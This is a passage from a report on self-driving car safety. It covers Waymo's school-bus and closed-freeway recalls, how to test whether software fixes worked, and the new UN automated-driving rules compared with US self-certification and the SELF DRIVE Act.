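Waymo also changes its software every few weeks or months, so the result for the 56.7 million miles is an average over many versions. The reductions in crashes have stayed large as the mileage has grown, which would be unlikely if new releases often made the cars much worse at avoiding crashes. But a release can damage a narrow skill that hardly affects the average, as Waymo's release of 20 August 2025 did.

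### Atlanta, Austin and the first fix

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo with no safety driver on board approached a school bus in Atlanta from a side street on the bus's right. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm (a stop sign that swings out from the side) out. The car stopped at first, then turned across the front of the bus, close to the children getting off, and drove away down the other side.

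NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October after seeing a media report of one incident. It knew of no other incidents, but inferred from the fleet's mileage that others were very likely.

Waymo explained the cause in the recall report it later filed, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included features to keep the car from blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. The August release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. Afterward, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

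Two parts of the software, each reasonable on its own, together caused a fault that neither had caused before. The car had detected the bus, since it was already stopping for it. As in the Tempe crash, the error came after detection, in how the software interpreted the situation.

Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, while investigating why more of its cars were passing buses. On 30 October the company decided to send out a correction before the next scheduled release, and it installed the update in stages between 5 and 17 November. With the new software, the cars no longer prioritize getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo believed the update made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

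The Austin school district disagreed, writing in a letter of 20 November that five incidents had occurred that month after Waymo said it had updated the software (Carrier Management, 2025). In one, a Waymo passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travel to and from school. On 24 November, Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it would comply with the district's request, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). She cited 19 documented incidents in Austin.

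Those five November incidents are weak evidence that the fix had failed. Waymo did not finish updating its fleet until 17 November, so some or all of the cars involved may have been running the old software. The last of the 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault was also before then, on 14 November.

Waymo's Safety Board decided on 2 December to issue a recall, after reviewing how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. The company filed the recall on 10 December. It covered 3,067 cars, all of which already had the update. In the United States, "recall" is the legal term for correcting a safety defect, so a company can complete a recall before announcing it.

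Waymo stressed in the report that no collisions had occurred and that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. That is a fair point about a child in plain view, but less reassuring about one who steps out from in front of the bus, because the bus hides the child from every sensor on the car until the last moment. The law requires drivers to stop so that the child's safety doesn't depend on anyone reacting in time.

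### Incidents after the fix

The incidents continued. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes one in Austin on 12 January and mentions another two days later. By early January, the Austin school district knew of 20 incidents that school year, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026). Later that month, the district was still asking Waymo to stop driving at school times. Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025, Education Week (2026) reported. Waymo's stated cause can't explain any of those nine that happened before the August release.

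On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 cars with Waymo's fifth-generation system. A recall query examines whether an earlier recall fixed the problem. Opening one does not mean the recall failed, but it can lead to a new or wider recall. NHTSA stated that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. NHTSA will assess the fix and look for the causes of the later incidents.

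NHTSA's filing refers to "a large number of reported incidents", but the agency withheld the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a post on a little-known blog that quotes the filing. Nobody outside Waymo and the government can therefore say how many times Waymo's cars have passed a stopped school bus. The press has reported 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, while the districts' own January figures were 20 and nine.

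"Most incidents came after the fix" sounds like proof that the fix didn't work. It isn't, because the period after the fix was longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it. Suppose that 60% of the incidents came later, and that the fleet meets the same number of stopped buses in every school week. The result then depends on when the later incidents ended:

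| Last incident NHTSA counted | School weeks after the fix | Change in incidents per week |
|---|---|---|
| Early March 2026 | About 13 | Up 4% |
| Early November 2026 | About 35 | Down 61% |

If the share was 80% instead of 60%, even the longer period would show no improvement. The public statement fits both a fix that removed most of the problem and one that did nothing.

Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no school bus citations since March 2026, St-Pierre (2026) reported in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*. The lack of citations is weak evidence of improvement, because someone has to record a violation and then issue a ticket for it. The first event that Waymo traced to the fault led to no citation. Schools were also closed for much of the summer.

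### The bus, the rule and the remote assistant

The 12 January incident involved a different kind of failure from the one that prompted Waymo's recall. At 7:55 on a clear morning, a bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped, as Texas law required because the road was undivided.

The car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to Waymo's remote assistance staff, who advise the cars but don't drive them. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus during the stop that morning, five of them driven by people.

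The known errors fall into three kinds, with a different remedy for each.

| Kind of error | What is known | What is not known |
|---|---|---|
| Perception: the system doesn't recognise the bus or its signals | On 12 January the car asked for help in identifying them | Whether it was unsure about the bus, unsure about the signals, or asks as a matter of routine |
| Decision: the system recognises the bus but drives on | Waymo traced the incidents behind the recall to this | Whether the same fault, or a related one, survived the update |
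| Remote staff: a person gives the car wrong information | An agent gave a wrong answer on 12 January | Why the agent answered "No", and how many other incidents involved remote staff |

More training images of school buses might help with a perception error, but they wouldn't help if the car recognises the bus but gives priority to something else. Neither more images nor a change to the car's priorities would correct a mistaken agent. The wording of the question may have contributed to the agent's mistake, because it asks both whether this is a school bus and whether its signals are active, and the agent could have meant "No" as an answer to either. That is only a guess, and the agent may instead have had a poor view or misread the picture.

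The car's reliance on the agent's answer is a separate weakness. The car had stopped correctly, and its cameras and lidar were pointed at the bus. A more cautious design would treat an agent's "No" as one piece of evidence and keep waiting while the car's sensors still detected a stop arm. It is not yet public whether Waymo's system had recognised the stop arms and let the agent overrule it.

The NTSB has not determined a probable cause for this incident or the others in Austin. A Senate investigation has also raised concerns about how self-driving companies use remote assistance staff, according to School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine.

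### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars had similar trouble with roadworks in 2026, and again it returned after a fix. According to the company's filing for NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix in April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put some precautions in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 cars.

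Waymo wrote that its cars had put too much weight on avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or" had not recognised the roadworks. The "and/or" combines a decision error with a perception error, so a reader can't tell how many of the 13 cars recognised the roadworks but drove in anyway. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Every car had the update by 29 June.

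Waymo's cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred them from the state's freeways, calling their driverless freeway operation "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide and filed another recall, for all 4,488 cars. It reported no collisions or injuries, and was still working on a remedy in late November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

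For now, Waymo's remedy is to keep its cars off freeways. In certification terms, it has narrowed the operational design domain (ODD), as it did earlier in the year for flooded roads. This is crude but reliable, because the car can avoid freeway construction zones without having to recognise them. It only has to identify freeways, which it can do from its map.

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, about junctions where a person directs traffic. One of its cars had followed an officer's directions and then crashed after something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had finished the related update on 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall.

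### How a fleet can be safe on average and still pass school buses

These failures don't contradict the crash statistics, because few of them led to a crash. The 12 citations came within about seven weeks, during which the fleet drove some 14 million miles. If the cars have 0.8 injury crashes per million miles, they would have about 11 over that distance. If they also illegally passed 100 buses in the same period, far more than anyone has reported, and one such pass in a thousand injures a child, the expected number of injury crashes would rise to 11.1, an increase too small for any statistical test to detect.

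Crashes at junctions and rear-end collisions happen every day and account for most of the crash rate. Drivers rarely encounter a stopped school bus, and almost always pass it without harming anyone, even when they break the law. A fleet's crash rate can therefore stay low for years while its cars break a rule meant to prevent a rare and terrible accident.

Waymo's overall crash record is a good reason not to withdraw the whole fleet, since passengers would go back to cars that crash more often. But it is a weak reason to reject Austin's request that Waymo stop driving there for a few hours on school days, because a fleet with that restriction would have kept most of the benefits of one without it.

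Because the cars share software, a fault in one release also reaches thousands of them within weeks, while one careless human driver passes only a few buses. A correction spreads just as quickly, which is the best argument for such fleets, provided that the company can tell whether the correction worked.

### Evidence that an update worked

The basic measure of how a car handles school buses is its failure rate, which is the number of times it behaved incorrectly divided by the number of times it met a stopped bus with its signals on. In a letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. It also asked for the exact software version in every incident, video of any remote assistance, and every relevant change to the system since March 2020 or planned for the following 120 days. The answers would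 make it possible to calculate a failure rate for each software version.

With such a count, the three-over-n formula means that a limit of one failure in 100,000 encounters requires 300,000 encounters without a failure. If each of 3,000 cars meets one stopped bus per school day, that takes 100 school days. The test is practical for a large fleet, but the count restarts with each release that affects behaviour around buses.

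The staged rollout in November 2025 was much too short to test the update. The cars had been receiving citations at a rate of 12 in 51 days. At that rate, they would receive about 2.8 during the 12-day rollout, including about 1.4 for updated cars if half the fleet had the update on average. Even if the update did nothing, there was about a one in four chance (e⁻¹·⁴) that updated cars would receive none. A better trial would give the update to a random half of the cars in each city and keep both versions running for months, so that season, traffic and school calendars affected both halves equally. The difficulty is as much ethical as practical, because the company would knowingly leave a fault in half its cars. Keeping those cars away from schools would protect children, but the two versions could then no longer be compared.

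Developers therefore do most of their testing before release, by replaying recorded encounters through the old and new software. A drop in total failures can hide new ones. Suppose the old version fails in 50 of 10,000 recorded encounters and the new one fails in 12, but the old version handled ten of those 12 correctly. The update has then fixed 48 failures, left two unfixed and introduced ten new ones. Someone needs to review those ten before the release goes out. Replaying recordings would probably have revealed failures of this kind in the August 2025 release, if the recordings had included enough stopped school buses and someone had checked those cases.

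Replay becomes less realistic once the new software brakes earlier or waits longer than the original car did, because the recorded traffic doesn't react as real drivers would. Replay also leaves out the remote staff unless testers include them. Testers could send these agents recorded scenes, some with active signals and some without, and count the wrong answers. Suppose that cars ask for help in one encounter out of ten and agents wrongly clear them to proceed in one request out of 500. The cars would then pass one stopped bus in 5,000, which is 20 times the limit of one in 100,000, even if the software made no mistakes of its own.

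Tests for new faults should start with the behavior that the update made less important. Before the fix, Waymo's software moved cars out of the way of priority vehicles. Waiting for a school bus now takes precedence, so testers should check whether a waiting car blocks a fire engine behind it. They should also count how often cars stop for parked buses with no signals on, and check whether other drivers rear-end the stopped cars.

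The overall crash rate is a useful last check for faults that nobody thought to test, but it takes a long time to reveal them. At 0.8 injury crashes per million miles, a fleet must drive about 36 million miles to have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% rise. At four million miles a week, that takes nine weeks, by which time the company may have installed another release. A smaller rise, or one confined to a rare situation, would take far longer to detect.

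## The UN rules of June 2026 and the American alternatives

On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulation, WP.29, approved the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems (ADSs). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the rules set no single performance figure. The manufacturer has to argue that its system is safe, and an authority or assessor has to judge the argument. The United States supported the rules, but its own regulator is planning something closer to a driving test. Congress has been considering a bill that would require manufacturers to make a safety argument but would not require anyone to approve it.

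### One set of requirements in two legal forms

WP.29 issued much the same requirements twice because its members work under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to the 1958 Agreement and is meant for places that use type approval, such as the European Union, Japan and South Korea, which recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to the 1998 Agreement, whose members include the United States, China and Canada.

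The second document has less legal force. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary of the drafts, calls it a non-binding template. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a slightly stronger duty, under which each country is expected to start the process of adopting some or all of the text and must explain why in writing if it decides it can't.

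Regulation No. 185 is not yet law either. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) notified governments that it was still a draft, although UN News had reported in June that it would enter into force in about a month. It will become law unless more than a fifth of the countries in the 1958 Agreement object within six months, so the earliest date is around 30 January 2027. It will cover cars, buses, lorries and quadricycles, which are small four-wheeled vehicles. The EU is expected to add it to its type-approval law, which applies to vehicles in place of most of the AI Act.

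WP.29 also amended about 90 older regulations so that they still make sense for vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals.

### What the manufacturer has to show

The UN rules require an ADS to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. This is a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's crash comparisons, so those comparisons would be useful evidence under the rules but wouldn't be enough to show compliance.

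The manufacturer must have a safety management system covering the whole life of the ADS, and must have it audited. The auditors examine how the company works, including who may stop a release and what happens to reports from the road. This requirement would have been the most useful one in Uber's case in 2018. An auditor who knew nothing about neural networks could have found that Uber's self-driving unit had no safety department.

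Testing has to combine simulation, test tracks and public roads, and regulators audit the manufacturer's choice of scenarios. The manufacturer also has to show that its simulator is credible. For example, the detector in the driverless taxi from the section on the ISO standards must start finding pedestrians at about 53 metres. Suppose it finds them at 60 metres on average in night-time simulations, but at 48 metres on average when engineers repeat some of the same scenarios with a dummy on a dark track. The simulator then overestimates the detection distance by 12 metres, which puts every night-time pass it has produced in doubt.

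An authority can run its own tests to confirm the manufacturer's results, and guidance on these tests is still being prepared, according to *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. A few such tests can reveal that the manufacturer's evidence is unreliable, but they can't establish that the car is safe. Suppose an authority repeats 20 of the manufacturer's tests, chosen at random. If one in ten of the reported results is wrong, the chance of catching at least one is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). But 20 passes would only put the car's own failure rate below about 15%.

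After approval, the car must record safety-relevant data, and the manufacturer must monitor its fleet and report significant safety events. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026)).

### Where learned components come in

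CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) describes the rules as strictly technology-neutral. CLEPA represents Europe's car-parts suppliers and says its experts helped shape the rules. Under technology-neutral rules, a manufacturer has to support the same conclusion about the whole car whether it uses a neural network or a hand-written program. The authority therefore learns about a network's training data and miss rate mainly from the safety case, which the manufacturer might organise using ISO/PAS 8800.

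Retraining is harder to handle. According to a paper on AI in vehicle safety that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, regulated systems do not learn on the road. A retrained network counts as a new version of the system, so the manufacturer has to verify, validate and assess it again, then install it under the software update rules in UN Regulation No. 156. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that WP.29 discussed guidance in 2023 that would require renewed certification before an AI update could significantly change a certified function.

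Much then depends on who decides whether a change is significant. An engineer could have classed Waymo's August 2025 release as routine, but it led the cars to drive past school buses.

The drafting group is already planning amendments. Its next meeting, due to open in The Hague on 7 December 2026, will cover end-to-end systems, SOTIF and the assessment of the "competent and careful driver", and the group expects to finish its final drafts by January 2029 (GlobalAutoRegs). Authorities will therefore probably have to judge their first cases before agreeing how to measure the competent and careful driver that the central requirement refers to. The FIA, the motoring federation, called the rules a beginning "rather than the definitive validation of this technology".

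### A safety case for pedestrians at night

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement about the system that could turn out to be false. Evidence is a test result, an analysis or a record from the road. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and it is often the weakest part because a long list of test results can seem convincing without an explanation.

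For the taxi, the main claim might be that at night, within its ODD, it avoids pedestrians in its path at least as well as a competent and careful driver. The developer breaks this claim into smaller ones that it can support separately. The figures below are invented, apart from the limits already worked out for the taxi.

| Claim | Evidence | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| The camera's network detects at least 999 in 1,000 pedestrians before the taxi is within 44.3 metres | 3,000 night-time encounters without a miss | By the three-over-n formula, the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence |
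| The test encounters resemble those in service | Counts of pedestrians by street and hour | The test contains each kind of street in the same proportion as the counts |
| The taxi stops once it has detected someone | 60 runs at a moving dummy on a wet track | Braking follows well-understood physics, so 60 runs can stand for many more |
| The detector stays this good after release | Weekly counts of pedestrians whom it detected late | A worse detector would produce more late detections |

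The case looks complete, and each row contains real work. A good assessor could still reject it.

### UL 4600 and the assessor's objections

UL, an American safety organisation, first published UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, in 2020. The standard lists subjects for developers and assessors that a safety case has to cover, with examples of hazards and of bad reasoning that developers might fall into. Where a listed item doesn't apply, the developer explains why. The standard also requires an assessment by people independent of the development team. It doesn't set a maximum miss rate or prescribe a method of testing.

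An assessor using such a list would probably begin with the 3,000 encounters and ask how the developer knows that the detector missed nobody. If staff counted pedestrians by watching the camera's recordings, they would have left out anyone too dark to see, and the detector's failure to spot those people wouldn't be counted as a miss. If the detector missed ten such people, the true miss rate is 10 in 3,010, or about 1 in 300. That is more than three times the limit, although the developer reported no misses. The developer needs a separate way of counting pedestrians, such as thermal cameras at the roadside.

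An average can also include conditions for which there is too little evidence. If only 300 of the encounters took place on unlit streets, the evidence shows only that the miss rate there is below 1%, a bound ten times the limit. The assessor could refuse the claim for those streets and accept it for the rest. The developer would then have to collect 2,700 more encounters on unlit streets or remove those streets from the ODD.

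The date of the evidence also matters. If the developer collected the encounters over three software releases, with 1,000 on each, the encounters on the release it wants to sell support a limit no lower than 3 in 1,000. The developer may argue that the releases hardly differ, but it has to support that argument.

The row on braking has a smaller fault. Sixty runs without a failure put the failure rate below 5%, and the physics describes the brakes but not the software that applies them. A car can detect someone and still not apply its emergency brakes, as happened with the Tesla in AAA's daytime tests.

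The most basic objection is that the table includes nothing about human drivers. The main claim compares the taxi with a competent and careful driver, but the case includes no estimate of how often such a driver fails to avoid a pedestrian at night. A detector could meet every limit in the table and still do worse than a careful person who slows down on a dark street.

UL 4600 also has developers attach measurements, called safety performance indicators, to their claims, so that data from the road can prove a claim wrong. Suppose the taxis have 1,000 night-time encounters a day. If the first claim is true, they should detect a pedestrian too late about once a day at most. Ten late detections a day for a week would refute the claim, even if nobody had been hurt. Like other field data, though, the indicator leaves out anyone the fleet never detects.

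An assessor can raise all of these objections without access to the network's weights, but must understand statistics and camera testing and have time to ask questions.

### Tesla certifies the Cybercab

American law has no such assessor, because manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal safety standard yet covers an ADS.

Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, is the most prominent current test of that system. On 3 September 2026 Tesla put a small number of them into commercial service in Austin and told NHTSA that they met every applicable standard. NHTSA opened an audit query, AQ26002, the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the audit covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles, and the agency will examine the process and data behind Tesla's certification. The agency will also consider how far Tesla relied on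 deciding that certain standards did not apply to the car.

Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, describes NHTSA's work on adapting its standards to automated vehicles, starting with the one on brakes. In June, the agency proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal, and Tesla certified its car less than three months later. Tesla may have a sound legal argument that a rule written for brakes operated by a driver's foot isn't "applicable" to a car without a driver. NHTSA uses an audit query to request that reasoning, and sending one doesn't mean that it has found a violation.

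The audit also does little to address concerns about perception. Even if Tesla justified its treatment of every pedal and mirror, the government would not have checked whether the Cybercab detects a pedestrian in the dark. NHTSA can open a defect investigation later, as it did with Waymo, but usually only after something has gone wrong.

A serious argument for self-certification is that delay can also lead to injuries. On the figures in the previous section, Waymo's cars have about 0.8 injury crashes per million miles, and human drivers in the same places have about 4. Delaying a fleet that drives four million miles a week by a year would therefore mean about 670 more injury crashes (3.2 per million miles × 208 million miles). But this assumes that the delayed system is as safe as Waymo's, which the approval process is meant to check.

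### NHTSA's planned tests

NHTSA wants to fill the gap with tests of how automated cars behave. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, described the plan in an interview that Bloomberg published in July and Claims Journal carried in *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The agency will first ask the public and the industry which "behavioral competencies" an automated car needs, then devise tests to measure them. It aims to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

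Morrison wants standards so objective that a manufacturer "can know with certainty" whether its vehicle meets them. American law also requires safety standards to be stated in objective terms, because manufacturers certify their own cars and must be able to tell in advance whether they comply. A requirement to drive like a competent and careful person doesn't easily satisfy that law.

Fixed tests work well for known failures. NHTSA could park a school bus with its lights flashing, send a car towards it and record whether the car stops and stays stopped. A test that checked only whether the car stopped would have passed the Waymo in Atlanta, which stopped for the bus and then drove round it.

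A car can often pass a fixed test without being able to handle conditions outside it. The Honda CR-V earned its "advanced" rating from IIHS with the clothing used in the test, but it couldn't handle every kind of clothing. Learned systems make this problem worse because a developer can add thousands of examples of the published scenario to the training data, even without intending to cheat.

Regulators can reduce the problem by testing across a range. Federal rules already let NHTSA choose any value within a range that a standard specifies, such as any speed up to a limit. Suppose a standard covers 1,000 combinations of speed, light, clothing and direction of crossing, and a car fails in 5% of them. If NHTSA draws 30 at random, it has a 79% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.95³⁰). If it always uses the same published 30, the developer can fix the failures among those and leave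 the rest. Testing across a range is also compatible with Morrison's aim, because the manufacturer knows the range in advance. However, the range will still omit any condition, such as reflective clothing, that nobody thought to include.

The UN also uses fixed tests. A working group on automatic emergency braking agreed in Tokyo in November 2026 to give priority to night-time pedestrian tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The new requirements would enter into force in September 2028, about a decade after AAA's 2019 tests exposed the problem, with transition periods lasting until 2030 or 2031.

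### The SELF DRIVE Act

The SELF DRIVE Act would bring the safety case into American law while keeping self-certification, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026), a revised text dated 8 February.

No manufacturer could sell an ADS without a safety case containing claims, arguments and evidence. The case would have to describe the sensors and backup systems, the ODD, the hazard analyses and the manufacturer's criteria for acceptable performance. It would also have to explain how the system meets a list of competencies, several of which match failures described earlier in this report. The system would have to detect and respond to vulnerable road users (whom the bill defines to include people in wheelchairs), school buses and emergency vehicles. It would also have to be able to obey traffic law and recognise the limits of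 its ODD.

The bill would also require a safety case for each version of the ADS, which is a sensible way to handle retraining. But this could be a heavy burden for a company that updates its software every few weeks, unless the company can reuse most of the previous case.

The bill's weaknesses are in what it leaves to the manufacturer. The safety case has to support "the conclusion of the manufacturer" that the system is safe enough. The manufacturer shows the case to NHTSA on request, and the bill doesn't require an independent assessor. The manufacturer can also choose whether to describe its safety management system, how it controls software changes and how it monitors cars in service. The UN rules make safety management and monitoring compulsory.

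NHTSA could set "objective content requirements" for a safety case. It could then easily punish a company that left out the section on pedestrians. But the taxi's safety case above would pass a check of its contents, because its faults are in the reasoning.

The bill's other main proposal is a national data repository. Manufacturers would report any crash where the ADS was active in the 30 seconds before impact and where, for example, someone died, an airbag deployed, police filed a report or a pedestrian was hit. They would also report their total mileage every quarter for at least five years. As Sidley explains, this would replace NHTSA's existing order on crash reports.

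Compulsory mileage reports would be an improvement, because outsiders now depend on whatever mileage a company chooses to publish. But total mileage doesn't show where the cars drove, so nobody could use it to match roads and cities as the study of Waymo's 56.7 million miles did. The repository also covers only crashes, so a car that passed a school bus without hitting anyone would not appear in it.

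States could no longer ban the sale of an ADS whose maker had developed a safety case, or demand their own crash reports. They would keep their powers over traffic law, registration and insurance, but could regulate the operation of vehicles only in ways unrelated to an ADS's design or performance. California barred Waymo from its freeways in November because of how the cars performed there, and Waymo could argue that this limit would prevent the state from issuing such an order.

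The bill would also settle most of the dispute over the Cybercab. It would bar federal standards from requiring controls that serve only a human driver in cars that never have a human driver, although passengers would need a way to tell the car to stop safely and let them out.

### Where the bills stand and who supports them

A House subcommittee sent the SELF DRIVE Act to the full Energy and Commerce Committee on 10 February by 12 votes to 11. Smart Cities Dive reported that Debbie Dingell, the bill's Democratic co-sponsor, withdrew her support and voted against the draft, though she told colleagues that she expected a bipartisan law eventually. In June, wtfvote.us' bill tracker *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) still listed the subcommittee vote as the latest action. The bill's deadline for the repository rule, 30 September 2026, has since passed.

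The full committee agreed much more easily on a separate vehicle safety bill, which it approved by 48 votes to 1 (Fleet Maintenance's *House committee advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which includes R2R provisions*). That bill is meant to be combined with the BUILD America 250 Act, a large highway bill with its own rules for automated lorries and buses.

The highway bill also relies on a safety case and self-certification. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* explains that the bill covers vehicles of at least 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), vehicles that carry many passengers and those that carry hazardous materials, so most robotaxis fall outside it. The bill would require a human operator on board vehicles carrying hazardous loads and vehicles, such as school buses, carrying children, according to Overdrive's *Parking, predatory truck leasing, ELD certification*. Ogozalek (2026)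 reported in *Graves* that a House committee had approved the bill, but that its chairman, Sam Graves, did not expect the full House to vote before the August recess. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

The industry mainly argues for a single national rule. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association (AVIA) told the House that clear national performance standards would give trucking companies the certainty they need to invest and would hold automated trucks to a rigorous standard. Uniform rules help when a lorry crosses several states in a day, but that is a weaker reason to remove state powers before the national standard exists. Under the SELF DRIVE Act, NHTSA would have until September 2027 to write that standard, and if it missed the deadline, it would only have to give Congress an explanation.

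Consumer advocates object to that exchange. In House testimony in January, Brooks (2026) of the Center for Auto Safety expressed "grave concerns" about the bill's "broad and unnecessary assertion of federal authority". Unions have also resisted it, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026).

Truckers do not all agree. OOIDA, which represents drivers who own their lorries, strongly supports the highway bill, but it cites truck parking, predatory leasing schemes and fraud, so its support is poor evidence of what drivers think about automation. Overdrive's *Trucker to Congress* (2026) reports one driver's appeal to keep people in automated lorries. Jobs are plainly part of the unions' and drivers' concern, but a person on board can also put out warning signs or deal with a shifted load, which are tasks that an argument about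 the driving software doesn't cover.

### Skilled judgement or fixed tests

The American proposals differ from the UN rules most in who makes the decision before a car goes on sale.

| | Evidence about driving | Who decides before sale | Safety management |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Safety case and three kinds of testing | Type-approval authority | Compulsory, with an audit |
| American law today | None specific to an ADS | Manufacturer | Not required |
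| SELF DRIVE Act | Safety case | Manufacturer | Optional part of the case |
| NHTSA's planned tests | Results of set tests | Manufacturer | Not yet known |

The argument for judgement is that nobody can list everything a car will meet. A safety case can deal with a hazard that no regulator has thought of, and an assessor who reads about reflective clothing can ask about it the next day, whereas a new federal test takes years.

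But the result then depends on the assessor. Suppose a safety case has four serious gaps and a competent assessor has a 60% chance of spotting each. The chance of finding all four is 0.6⁴, or 13%. An equally good, independent second assessor raises that chance to 50%. If both assessors trained in the same place and overlook the same gaps, the second adds almost nothing. The same calculation applies to a camera and a lidar trained on the same labels.

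Mutual recognition makes each authority's competence matter more. The draft UN regulation sets competence requirements for authorities. In January Switzerland asked whether these would also apply to countries that only accept other countries' approvals, and Britain replied that they bind only the authority that grants an approval (GlobalAutoRegs). This is reasonable because a small country can't examine every car. But a manufacturer can choose where to apply, and other countries will rely on the authority it picks. Manufacturers also commonly pay the technical services that test vehicles for an authority, which gives those services a reason not to seem difficult.

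Fixed tests avoid most of this. If NHTSA buys a car and it hits the dummy, the manufacturer can't win the dispute with a better-written argument. Courts can enforce such a rule, small companies know what they have to do, and anyone with a track can repeat the test. A car can pass without being generally competent, which is a reason not to rely on tests alone, but failing a simple test is still excellent evidence that something is wrong.

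The UN rules already combine safety cases with tests to some extent, because an authority can run tests to confirm the claims in a safety case. In the United States, NHTSA could turn the competencies in the SELF DRIVE Act into tests over wide ranges, and require a safety case for whatever the tests leave out. Its 2020 objection, that developers had no agreed way to evaluate safety information, carries less weight now that the United States has supported a global rule built on such an evaluation. NHTSA would still need an assessor whom the manufacturer neither employs nor chooses, and neither its plan nor the bill provides one.

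## Standards shared with aviation, rail and medicine

Car regulators are not the only ones short of assessors who can judge learned software. Companies are bringing similar software to the regulators of aircraft, trains and medical devices, who also have to approve it without a complete specification of what it must recognise. Cross-sectoral standards would give all of them some common rules. The argument for such standards has three premises:

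1. Several industries use similar neural networks to interpret images.
2. These networks fail in similar ways.
3. Each industry is inventing its own terms, evidence and assessors.

If all three are true, the industries could save work and learn from one another's mistakes by writing part of the rules together.

### How well the premises hold

Different industries use similar networks. SMIRK, the experimental emergency-braking system, finds pedestrians with an openly available detector called YOLOv5. Billeter, Brunner and colleagues used the same detector in *Certification Scheme For Artificial Intelligence Based Systems* to find excavators and cranes on building sites. Developers of X-ray software often start from networks that others have trained on everyday photographs, as Feifel and colleagues did for pedestrian detection.

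The failures also have similar causes. *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control* (Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska, 2022) points out that a low sun in line with the rails can saturate a train's camera and hide a signal, and that a spot on the lens can hide an obstacle. In medicine, networks often do worse at a new hospital. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, and in three of five comparisons they did significantly worse on X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied training data. A pedestrian detector trained in one city could do worse in another for much the same reason.

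The car and aviation industries use similar labels for different things, which makes them easy to confuse. At Level 3 on SAE's scale for cars, a person must be ready to take over, but Level 3 in European aviation covers systems that may run without human intervention. ASIL D is the strictest integrity level for cars, while level D is the second most lenient for aircraft software. In December 2024, SAE International added a 25-page taxonomy for aviation, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024).

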